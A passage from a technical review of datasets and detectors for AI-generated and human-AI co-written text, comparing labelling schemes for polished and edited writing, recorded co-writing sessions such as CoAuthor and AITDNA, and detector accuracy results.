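and calls the passage human if s is below a threshold. Otherwise it calls the passage AI-generated if z₁ exceeds z₂ by a set margin, and polished if not. Huang and colleagues set the threshold for s so that only 0.005% of human passages would fail the first step, and the margin so that at most 0.1% of polished passages would be called AI-generated. These are the text-based detector's results on ordinary prose from the papers:

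| True class | Judged human | Judged polished | Judged AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Polished | 34.5% | 65.4% | 0.1% |
| AI-generated | 21.3% | 0.1% | 78.6% |

The detector often misclassified polished prose as human and almost never as AI-generated. It labelled 67% of polished passages from mathematical proofs as human, probably because the model that polished them had less wording to change.

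The extra class made the biggest difference on an outside set of peer reviews. Huang and colleagues' earlier two-class detectors wrongly flagged 17% to 42% of human-written reviews that a model had polished, even at the same very low false positive rate. The three-class text detector labelled only 1.1% of the easier polished reviews and 2.3% of the harder ones as AI-generated, and it still recognised at least 97.9% of the model-written reviews. It labelled about half of the harder polished reviews as human, which does no harm under a policy that allows polishing but would be a serious weakness under one that bans all use of AI.

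In any given month, the detectors judged at most 1.1% of the passages in recent papers to be polished and up to 31.1% to be AI-generated. Huang and colleagues infer that researchers now use models for much more than polishing. That is plausible, since the passages that failed the human test leaned strongly towards the AI-generated class. But the detectors classify many polished texts as human, so the share of lightly polished passages must be higher than 1.1%.

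The training data may also be too narrow, because every polished passage came from one prompt and one round of rewriting. Huang and colleagues drafted most of their own paper's main text, had Claude models polish it and then revised it again. They also wrote some passages in Chinese for the models to translate. A detector trained only on single-pass polishing may well misclassify such text. In their public demo, they merge the polished class with the human one and report only AI-generated text as AI.

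Commercial detectors have also added a class of this kind. GPTZero introduced the label "Lightly edited by AI" and reported that its detector identifies 65% of polished documents as polished rather than wholly human or wholly AI-generated. The company expected the label to appear on 4.4% of the documents users submit.

### Four classes and six

A single polished class still covers everything from corrected commas to a reorganised argument. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, divide it in two. They started from 1,403 human texts (600 news articles, 599 five-sentence stories and 204 introductions to computer science papers) and had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each make three versions:

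| Class | What the model received | What it could change | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low AI involvement | The full text | Wording, one sentence at a time | The person |
| High AI involvement | The full text | Sentences and their organisation | Arguably the person for content and the AI for structure |
| Fully AI-generated | A brief opening | Everything after the opening | Arguably the AI |

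As in CUDRT, the prompt determines the label, however much the model changed the text. To check that the prompts had worked, Zhao and colleagues looked for an edit distance that would separate low from high involvement, and found one for every combination of model and genre. The best cutoff was 0.23 for GPT-4o's news articles and 0.61 for its five-sentence stories, so a text with 40% of its characters changed would look heavily edited as news and lightly edited as a story. A corpus builder assigning these classes by edit distance would need a different cutoff for each genre.

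Zhao and colleagues' detector classified 98% of the news articles correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on the stories was 97% with GPT-4o and nearly 100% with Claude. Accuracy was lower on the paper introductions, at 73% for GPT-4o and 93% for Claude, and with only 204 sources the detector had little training data. The scores are high partly because the prompts made the classes so distinct. A simple text classifier with no pretrained language model reached 87% on the GPT-4o news articles and 95% on the Claude ones, so much of the difference between classes must lie in surface features. Real users don't limit themselves to three prompts, and their texts would fall between these classes.

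The scheme has no class for a text that a model wrote and then rewrote, which is one of ARB's four versions. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) also uses four classes but treats the creator and the editor of a text as separate roles. Its detector looks for signs of the creator in how a text's arguments connect, and for signs of the editor in the style of its smallest units of discourse. The detector did better than 12 other methods. This result fits ARB's distinction between content and wording, because a person's argument can remain after a model rewords the text.

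The largest multi-class collection comes from a 2025 contest at PAN, a long-running series on text forensics. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, describe more than half a million texts in six classes, which the organisers drew mainly from existing corpora, MixSet among them. Those corpora vary greatly in size, and the organisers used different ones for testing, so the proportions of the classes changed sharply from one portion to the next:

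| Class | Training | Development | Test | Winning team's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 26.1% | 17.0% | 24.5% | 62.7% |
| Human, then polished by a model | 33.0% | 16.9% | 30.7% | 85.2% |
| Model, then disguised as human | 31.6% | 14.0% | 17.9% | 68.2% |
| Human opening, continued by a model | 3.7% | 51.2% | 16.2% | 73.5% |
| Deeply mixed | 5.2% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 94.8% |
| Model, then edited by a person | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 2.4% |

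Texts that a model had continued were rare in the training data but made up half of the development data, which teams used to compare their detectors. A team that chose its detector by overall accuracy on the development data would have been choosing mostly by performance on that one class. The contest avoided part of this problem by ranking teams on average recall across the six classes, but that average gave the 225 deeply mixed texts in the development data as much weight as the 37,170 continued ones. The organisers' baseline detector had an average recall of 69% on the development data and 48% on the test data, while its accuracy was 57% on both.

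The winning team's detector reached an average F1 of 0.65, against 0.48 for the baseline. It labelled a third of the wholly human texts as polished by a model, an error rate that would be too high for a school that bans such tools. It also mistook 24% of the disguised model texts for polished human ones, a class that differs from them mainly in who wrote the draft.

The recall for deeply mixed text is probably too high. Every test example of that class came from one earlier contest, whose builders used a single small model, so a detector could succeed by recognising that collection's peculiarities. By contrast, no team correctly classified even 48% of the organisers' own writing, a varied set of emails, letters, reports and reviews from their daily work. That set has only 1,115 texts, but it is the closest to ordinary use.

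The organisers also removed texts that a model had written with no human involvement or disguise, so none of the six classes fits an essay that a student copies straight from a chatbot. Anyone using the corpus to train a general detector would have to add a class for such texts.

### Labelling the degree of editing

More classes reduce the problem of drawing boundaries but don't remove it. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, replace classes with a score for how much a model changed a human text. Huang and colleagues describe the calculation. A program turns the original and the edited text into embeddings and measures the cosine distance d between them, which is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction. The label is then

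degree = (d − 0.03) ÷ 0.12

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. A distance of 0.03 or less therefore counts as no editing, and 0.15 or more counts as fully AI. In use, the detector has to estimate the degree from the edited text alone.

Users who need a label instead of a score can set thresholds. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) classifies texts with EditLens scores under 0.16 as human, from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited and above 0.63 as AI-generated. Thai and colleagues report an F1 of 94.7% when they use the scores to sort texts into two classes and 90.4% for three.

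Part of the signal is vocabulary that editing models tend to add. According to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint*, "notably" was 27 times as common in edited texts as in human ones, and "consequently" was about 21 times as common.

The embedding distance mostly reflects meaning, which is an odd basis for a label about editing. A text could get a low score after a model replaced nearly every word but kept the sense, and a letter could get a higher score after a model added one new claim and changed nothing else. This may suit a teacher who cares about ideas, but it is a fault for one who cares about wording.

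MixDetect instead computes its score from individual words. Bao and colleagues multiply the scope of the editing (how much of the text the model changed) by its intensity (how strongly it changed those parts). Heavy changes to a fifth of a text (0.2 × 0.9) and light changes to nearly all of it (0.9 × 0.2) both give 0.18. Keeping the two factors separate lets a user distinguish a rewritten introduction from light edits throughout. The combined scores still ranked texts much as EditLens did, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94 in two versions of the detector.

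A detector may be able to measure the degree of AI editing without being trained on degree labels. Huang and colleagues trained two-class detectors only on human and fully AI-generated passages. Averaged over several datasets, the image-based one had a rank correlation of 0.649 with the degree of editing, compared with 0.651 for the best version of EditLens, which was trained on degree, and 0.420 for Binoculars. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports a similar result for simple two-class classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. This helps builders with limited budgets, although a correlation of 0.65 still leaves many texts in the wrong order.

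### Benchmarks for light polishing

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, asked whether minimally polished text should count as AI-generated and tested how detectors treat it. They took 300 human texts from MixSet and had five models polish each one in 11 ways. Four prompts described the degree of polishing in words, from "extremely minor" to "major", and seven asked the model to change a set share of the words, from 1% to 75%. They removed versions that strayed too far from the original meaning, which left about 15,000 texts. The 12 detectors they tested often failed to distinguish minor from major polishing.

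In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) had ten models polish 400 Arabic articles from 2020 or earlier at settings of 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%. With the originals, this makes 16,400 texts. All of them are labelled human, so any text flagged as AI is a false positive. Originality.AI, a commercial detector, classified 92% of the original articles as human, but only 12% after Mistral or Gemma 3 had polished them at the 10% setting.

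"Ten percent" is misleading here because the models did not follow the instruction closely. Almohaimeed and colleagues measured the share of distinct words that the original and the polished version have in common. If a model replaces a tenth of the vocabulary, that share should be about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89%, Mistral 65% and Gemma 3 45%, so Gemma replaced well over a third of the vocabulary. Originality.AI passed 90% of the articles Claude had polished, almost as many as before polishing. Much of the collapse may therefore come from heavy rewriting rather than slight polishing. But the amount of change doesn't explain everything, since Llama 3 70B changed the text slightly more than Mistral did and 76% of its articles still passed.

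The commercial tests used only 100 articles, which the team entered by hand. Originality.AI's results for the 10% and 25% settings are identical for all ten models, even though most models changed more words at 25%. This is hard to explain without a mistake somewhere, so the figures are better evidence of a large effect than of its exact size. Corpus builders should label polished texts by measuring the changes, because the percentage in the prompt may not match how much the model changed.

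### One paragraph under every scheme

The polished peer review gets a different label in almost every scheme:

| Scheme | Label for the polished review |
|---|---|
| MixSet, two classes | Machine-written |
| Arabic polishing benchmark | Human |
| ARB | Human content, model-rewritten wording |
| SnapJudge, three classes | Polished (the public demo reports it as human) |
| Zhao and colleagues, four classes | Low AI involvement |
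| PAN 2025, six classes | Human-written, then machine-polished |
| EditLens | 0.5, or "edited", if the embedding distance is 0.09 |

Zhao and colleagues' scheme bases the label on the reviewer's request. If the reviewer had let the model reorganise the paragraph and it had returned exactly the same words, the label would have been "high AI involvement". EditLens would give both cases the same score, because it compares only the texts.

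A corpus can serve several of these schemes if its builder stores more than the final label. Anyone who has the original draft, the prompt and the model's name can later label the polished review as human, machine-written or something in between, and calculate how heavily it was edited. Perrone and Romano's public release of ARB comes close to this, with separate fields for the origin of the content, the origin of the wording and the name of the generator, and an identifier that links each text to its source.

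## Texts edited by people and recorded writing sessions

In most of the mixed corpora so far, a program chose which words a model would write, though people edited some of LLMTrace's texts by hand. Researchers can instead leave that choice to people, by paying them to edit a model's output or by recording writers who use a model as they work.

### Expert editors

*Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) starts from 2,187 requests, each with a human answer, taken from an existing collection. The requests ask for summaries, rewritten passages, answers to questions and open-ended writing. One of ten open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, also answered each request. Twenty-five experienced editors, paid about $20 an hour, then corrected the machine answers' facts, style and flow, and two lead editors checked their work. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B also edited every machine answer, with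 three prompts each. The human answer, the machine answer, the expert edit and the six model edits make nine versions of each item, or 19,683 texts in all.

The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of an answer, but the editors changed about 70% on average. Some said that rewriting a whole section could be easier than repairing it. GPT-4o changed about 60% and Llama about 80%, although two of their three prompts set the same 20% to 40% range. As in the Arabic polishing benchmark, the percentage in the instructions was a poor predictor of how much text was changed.

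These are some of the AUROC scores:

| Texts compared | Binoculars | Token probability under Qwen2 7B | Detector trained on MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and machine | 0.839 | 0.878 | 0.737 |
| Human and expert-edited machine | 0.612 | 0.780 | 0.641 |
| Human and GPT-4o-edited machine | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.654 |
| Human and Llama-edited machine | 0.799 | 0.845 | 0.678 |
| Expert-edited machine and unedited machine | 0.768 | 0.687 | 0.609 |

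Binoculars' score fell 23 points when experts had edited the machine answers, but only four to six when another model had. The models' versions were on average less than half as long as the originals. Short texts are usually harder to detect, so part of the four-to-six-point drop probably came from length rather than rewording. In ARB, too, a second pass through a model reduced detectors' recall only slightly.

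The detectors give conflicting results on whether expert-edited answers are closer to human or machine writing. Binoculars separated the edited answers more easily from the unedited machine answers than from the human ones, so by that measure they look more human. By the Qwen2 probabilities, they look more like machine writing. A corpus builder therefore can't choose a label for edited texts by checking which class they resemble.

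Beemo has two weaknesses as training data. Its human answers averaged 153 tokens, its machine answers 216 and its expert-edited answers 184, so a detector could use length as a shortcut for telling them apart. The editors worked only on machine texts, so a detector could also learn signs of professional editing and treat them as signs of a machine draft.

A corpus with edited human texts would avoid the second problem. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses such data. Researchers edited 45 human abstracts and 45 AI-generated counterparts, and the study analyses 869 keystroke logs of these sessions, with about 270 edits in each. It dropped another 22 sessions because the editors seemed to have used AI themselves.

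### Recording writers with GPT-3

For *CoAuthor*, Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) recorded people writing with GPT-3. They paid 63 crowd workers $2.50 a session to spend at least ten minutes on a story or an argumentative essay. When a writer pressed the tab key, the program offered up to five continuations. The writer could accept one, edit it or ignore them all, and the program logged every insertion, deletion, cursor movement and suggestion with a timestamp.

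The texts from the 1,445 sessions averaged 418 words. Writers asked for suggestions about 12 times per session, accepted one 72% of the time and wrote 73% of the final text themselves.

The log records who produced every character, but the builder still has to choose the labels. Suppose GPT-3 suggests "She kept the letters in a tin under the bed" and the writer changes it to "She kept the receipts in a biscuit tin under the bed". Span labels would divide these 11 words into five pieces, with "receipts" and "biscuit" as one-word human spans. With a single label for the sentence, the builder would have to either ignore the writer's two words or add a separate class for mixed sentences.

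Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts*, used a third class, "human-AI collaborative", for such sentences. They trained detectors on CoAuthor and scored them with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect labels. The best detector reached only 0.40. When the researchers told it exactly where the author changed, it reached 0.52, so finding the boundaries was only part of the difficulty.

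Short passages also made detection harder. In nearly half of the test texts, runs of sentences with the same label averaged three sentences or fewer, with longer runs given more weight. Even with the true boundaries, the best detector scored 0.45 on those texts, compared with 0.65 on texts whose runs averaged more than six sentences.

Zeng and colleagues also point out that writers chose the suggestions they liked best. The machine sentences they kept may therefore be closer to human writing than GPT-3's usual output. Most spliced corpora lack this selection because a program inserts the model's first reply into the text.

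Even the score of 0.40 may be too high, because Zeng and colleagues split the texts at random. The same person could write up to five texts on one prompt, so the detector was probably tested on some of the same writers and subjects it was trained on.

### AITDNA

*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* describes AITDNA, a newer set of recorded writing sessions. Nils Dycke, Marina Sakharova and colleagues recruited 99 people at a university, in writing workshops and through a crowdsourcing site. In a session of about 90 minutes, each participant wrote one text alone and three with a model. The target length was 350 to 450 words, and the standard instructions allowed ten minutes per text.

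The participants argued a position, wrote a creative piece or explained a subject they knew. Two of the eight sessions were for postgraduate students and covered scientific writing, including a few peer reviews. For each co-written text, the program picked one of five models at random: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Scout or Qwen2.5 7B.

Participants could ask the model to continue from any point or to revise a selected passage, and they could add their own instruction. They then accepted or rejected the result. The team used the log to label the origin of every token as human, machine or mixed. A token is mixed if, for example, the model corrected a human word. The corpus also links each machine or mixed token to the prompt that produced it.

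The participants wrote 452 texts. The team discarded any text with more than 60 characters pasted from outside the editor, because the pasted words might have come from another model. That left 362 texts, 95 of which people had written alone.

### How the manufactured texts compare

The team compared AITDNA with CoAuthor and four manufactured corpora. SenDetEx contains human texts with machine sentences inserted. In BD, ChatGPT replaced parts of student essays. From DetectRL, the team used only the human texts that a model had polished.

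| Corpus | Source of the mixing | Machine tokens | Changes of author per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITDNA | Recorded sessions | 50.9% | 23.3 |
| CoAuthor | Recorded sessions | 24.1% | 20.3 |
| SenDetEx | Inserted sentences | 31.0% | 13.6 |
| BD | Replaced passages | 65.7% | 2.8 |
| MixSet | Revised texts | 64.6% | 31.5 |
| DetectRL | Polished texts | 63.7% | 50.3 |

The clearest mismatch is in BD, where authorship changes about three times in an essay, compared with 23 times in AITDNA. A detector trained on BD would learn to look for long passages by a single author, which are much rarer in the recorded texts. DetectRL has the opposite problem, with more than twice as many changes as AITDNA.

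The team also compared the reading difficulty and sentence structure of the human and machine passages in each corpus. Human passages were more complex than machine ones only in CoAuthor and MixSet. The gap was largest in DetectRL, while AITDNA's fell between those of the other corpora.

Perrone and Romano summarise the study as showing that synthetic corpora misrepresent co-writing in the share of machine words, the number of changes of author and the difference in language. This summary is fair for BD and DetectRL, but the case against MixSet is weaker because AITDNA's averages seem to include the 95 texts that people wrote alone. If they do, AITDNA's 267 co-written texts must average about 69% machine tokens and 32 changes of author, almost the same as MixSet's texts.

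The counts for MixSet, BD and DetectRL are also less certain than those from the logs, because the team compared each human original with its revised version and treated the words found in both as human. If a model rewrote a whole sentence but happened to use "the" in the same place, the comparison could count two extra changes of author. That may explain part of DetectRL's high figure.

### One essay and three values of τ

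For a whole document, *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* uses a threshold, τ, to turn the recorded origins into a label:

machine share = machine tokens ÷ all tokens

The document is labelled machine-written if its machine share is at least τ and human-written otherwise. TSM-Bench uses the same symbol for a different threshold, which the detector applies to scores.

Suppose a model writes the 120-word conclusion of a student's 400-word essay and corrects 60 of the student's other words. Counted in words instead of tokens, the machine share is 120 ÷ 400, or 30%. The formula leaves the 60 corrected words out of the machine count because their origin is mixed. Counting them as machine-written would raise the share to 180 ÷ 400, or 45%.

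| τ | Label if corrected words are mixed | Label if corrected words are machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Machine | Machine |
| 0.4 | Human | Machine |
| 0.5 | Human | Human |

A university that bans all use of models would want a τ close to 0. One that objects only when the model wrote most of the essay could use 0.5.

Many corpora don't state a τ. DetectRL and MixSet in effect set it to 0, since they label all these texts as machine-written even though some contain no machine tokens. At 0.5, about a third of these texts would be labelled human. Training a detector on both sets of labels would give it contradictory labels for that third.

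The choice of τ also affects test scores. When the team varied τ from 0.1 to 0.5, the F1 of a simple zero-shot detector changed by at least 0.07 on every corpus and by as much as 0.8 on SenDetEx. Very few texts in SenDetEx have a machine share above 40%, so a high τ leaves almost no positive examples.

### Grading what the student contributed

Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, grade texts by the student's contribution instead of by a share of words. Their corpus, GEDE, contains 916 student essays from before ChatGPT and more than 12,500 machine versions, mostly by GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. It has eight levels:

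| Level | How the essay came about |
|---|---|
| Human | The student wrote it alone |
| Improve-Human | A model made small corrections to grammar and language |
| Rewrite-Human | A model rewrote the student's essay |
| Summary | A model wrote an essay from a summary of the student's |
| Task and Summary | The model also saw the essay question |
| Task | The model saw only the question |
| Rewrite-LLM | A second model rewrote a machine essay |
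| Humanize | A paraphrasing program disguised a machine essay |

A school can then set its policy as a cutoff between two levels, which is easier to explain to students than a percentage of tokens. However, the eight levels contain only about five degrees of student contribution, because the student contributes the same points at both summary levels and nothing at the last three.

GEDE is also a manufactured corpus. No student asked for the corrections, and a program wrote the summaries that stand in for a student's notes. Real notes might be fragmentary or include points that the student later dropped.

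Gehring and Paaßen trained a RoBERTa detector on only the Human and Task levels, a common way to train detectors. It caught 99.8% of the Task essays when they set the threshold to flag 5% of untouched human essays. When they set the threshold to flag 5% of lightly improved human essays instead, it caught 52%, and with rewritten human essays it caught 30%. The detector had learned to separate models' essays from untouched student essays, which is a different task from enforcing a policy that allows revision. They recommend training on all the levels but did not test this.

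Training on the largest group of student essays, university assignments from the BAWE collection, gave the worst results. A detector trained on them had an AUROC of 0.56 on essays from an online forum, while one trained on the forum essays reached 0.875 on the university ones. Part of the reason may be that Gehring and Paaßen cut all the essays to 320 words. The forum essays averaged about 300 words, but university assignments are usually much longer, so many would have lost their endings. The models' essays were complete, so the detector could have learned to identify human essays by their missing endings.

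### Which detectors do well on recorded texts

The AITDNA team also ran the same detectors on all six corpora, with τ fixed at 0.5. These are the AUROC scores of a zero-shot detector that uses token probabilities and of TMR, the strongest open trained detector in most of the tests:

| Corpus | Token probability | TMR |
|---|---|---|
| AITDNA | 0.815 | 0.779 |
| CoAuthor | 0.702 | 0.564 |
| SenDetEx | 0.546 | 0.645 |
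| BD | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| DetectRL | 0.559 | 0.787 |
| MixSet | 0.474 | 0.663 |

The zero-shot detector did better than the trained one on both recorded corpora but worse on all four manufactured corpora. Someone who chose between them by their scores on manufactured texts would therefore have picked the weaker one for recorded writing. The team warns that some manufactured texts could overlap with the trained detectors' training data, which may have raised those detectors' scores on the manufactured corpora.

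Trained detectors can perform well. Two commercial ones, GPTZero and Pangram, did best on AITDNA, with F1 scores of 0.908 and 0.932 on whole documents. The team didn't run them on the other corpora because that would have cost more than $1,500.

GPTZero wrongly flagged 11.5% of the texts below the threshold and Pangram 15.5%. These rates overstate the detectors' errors because the test counted a verdict of "mixed" as "machine". The published scores imply that 148 texts fell below the threshold and that people wrote 95 of them alone, so about 53 involved a model. A detector that correctly called one of those 53 texts mixed would have been marked wrong.

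Because AITDNA stores the prompts, researchers can also use it to test detectors under a policy that permits polishing and forbids other uses. GPTZero's F1 was 0.869 for finding machine sentences and 0.255 for finding only the forbidden ones. Some drop is expected, because the detector isn't given the prompt. But another detector that flagged nearly every sentence scored 0.567 on the second task, and GPTZero should have caught most of the forbidden sentences, since they are a subset of the machine ones. Its very low score may therefore be due to how the team ran the test.

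The recorded texts otherwise support the findings from manufactured ones. Detection was harder in CoAuthor when the author changed often, and in Beemo when people had edited the machine text. Both effects had also appeared in LLMTrace. The results differ mainly on where and how often the author changes, and on which detector to choose.

### The cost of recording

AITDNA took about 170 hours of participants' time at four texts per 90-minute session, or nearly 40 minutes for each co-written text that passed the filter. LLMTrace has about 27,700 mixed texts, and collecting that many at the same rate would take more than 17,000 hours. CoAuthor was cheaper, with about $3,600 in payments to writers, but it offered them only one kind of help from one model.

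AITDNA's builders consider their corpus large enough for testing detectors but too small for most training. To check that it is large enough for testing, they drew 20 random samples of AITDNA's size from CoAuthor. The detectors' scores on these samples were close to their scores on the full CoAuthor corpus in 15 of 16 comparisons.

Recorded sessions are also harder to update for new models than manufactured corpora. A builder could rerun LLMTrace's prompts with a new model, but not a CoAuthor session, because the writer's next sentence depended on what GPT-3 had suggested. Covering a new model would require recording new writers. AITDNA's newest models already date from 2025.

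A laboratory also changes how people write. AITDNA required participants to use the model in the co-writing tasks, and its editor had no chat window, although many people use models through one. *NIRVANA* (2026) describes a system closer to this common use, in which students wrote essays in an editor with ChatGPT built in. The program logged their questions, ChatGPT's replies, their keystrokes and anything they copied and pasted.

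Sessions in which people paste in a whole AI-generated text and edit it lightly are especially hard to record. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) reports that no public dataset captures them. Its researchers simulated 400 such sessions, with pasted blocks making up 90% to 98% of each document. AITDNA's filter would remove a real session of this kind if the text came from another program, because the log would not show who wrote it.
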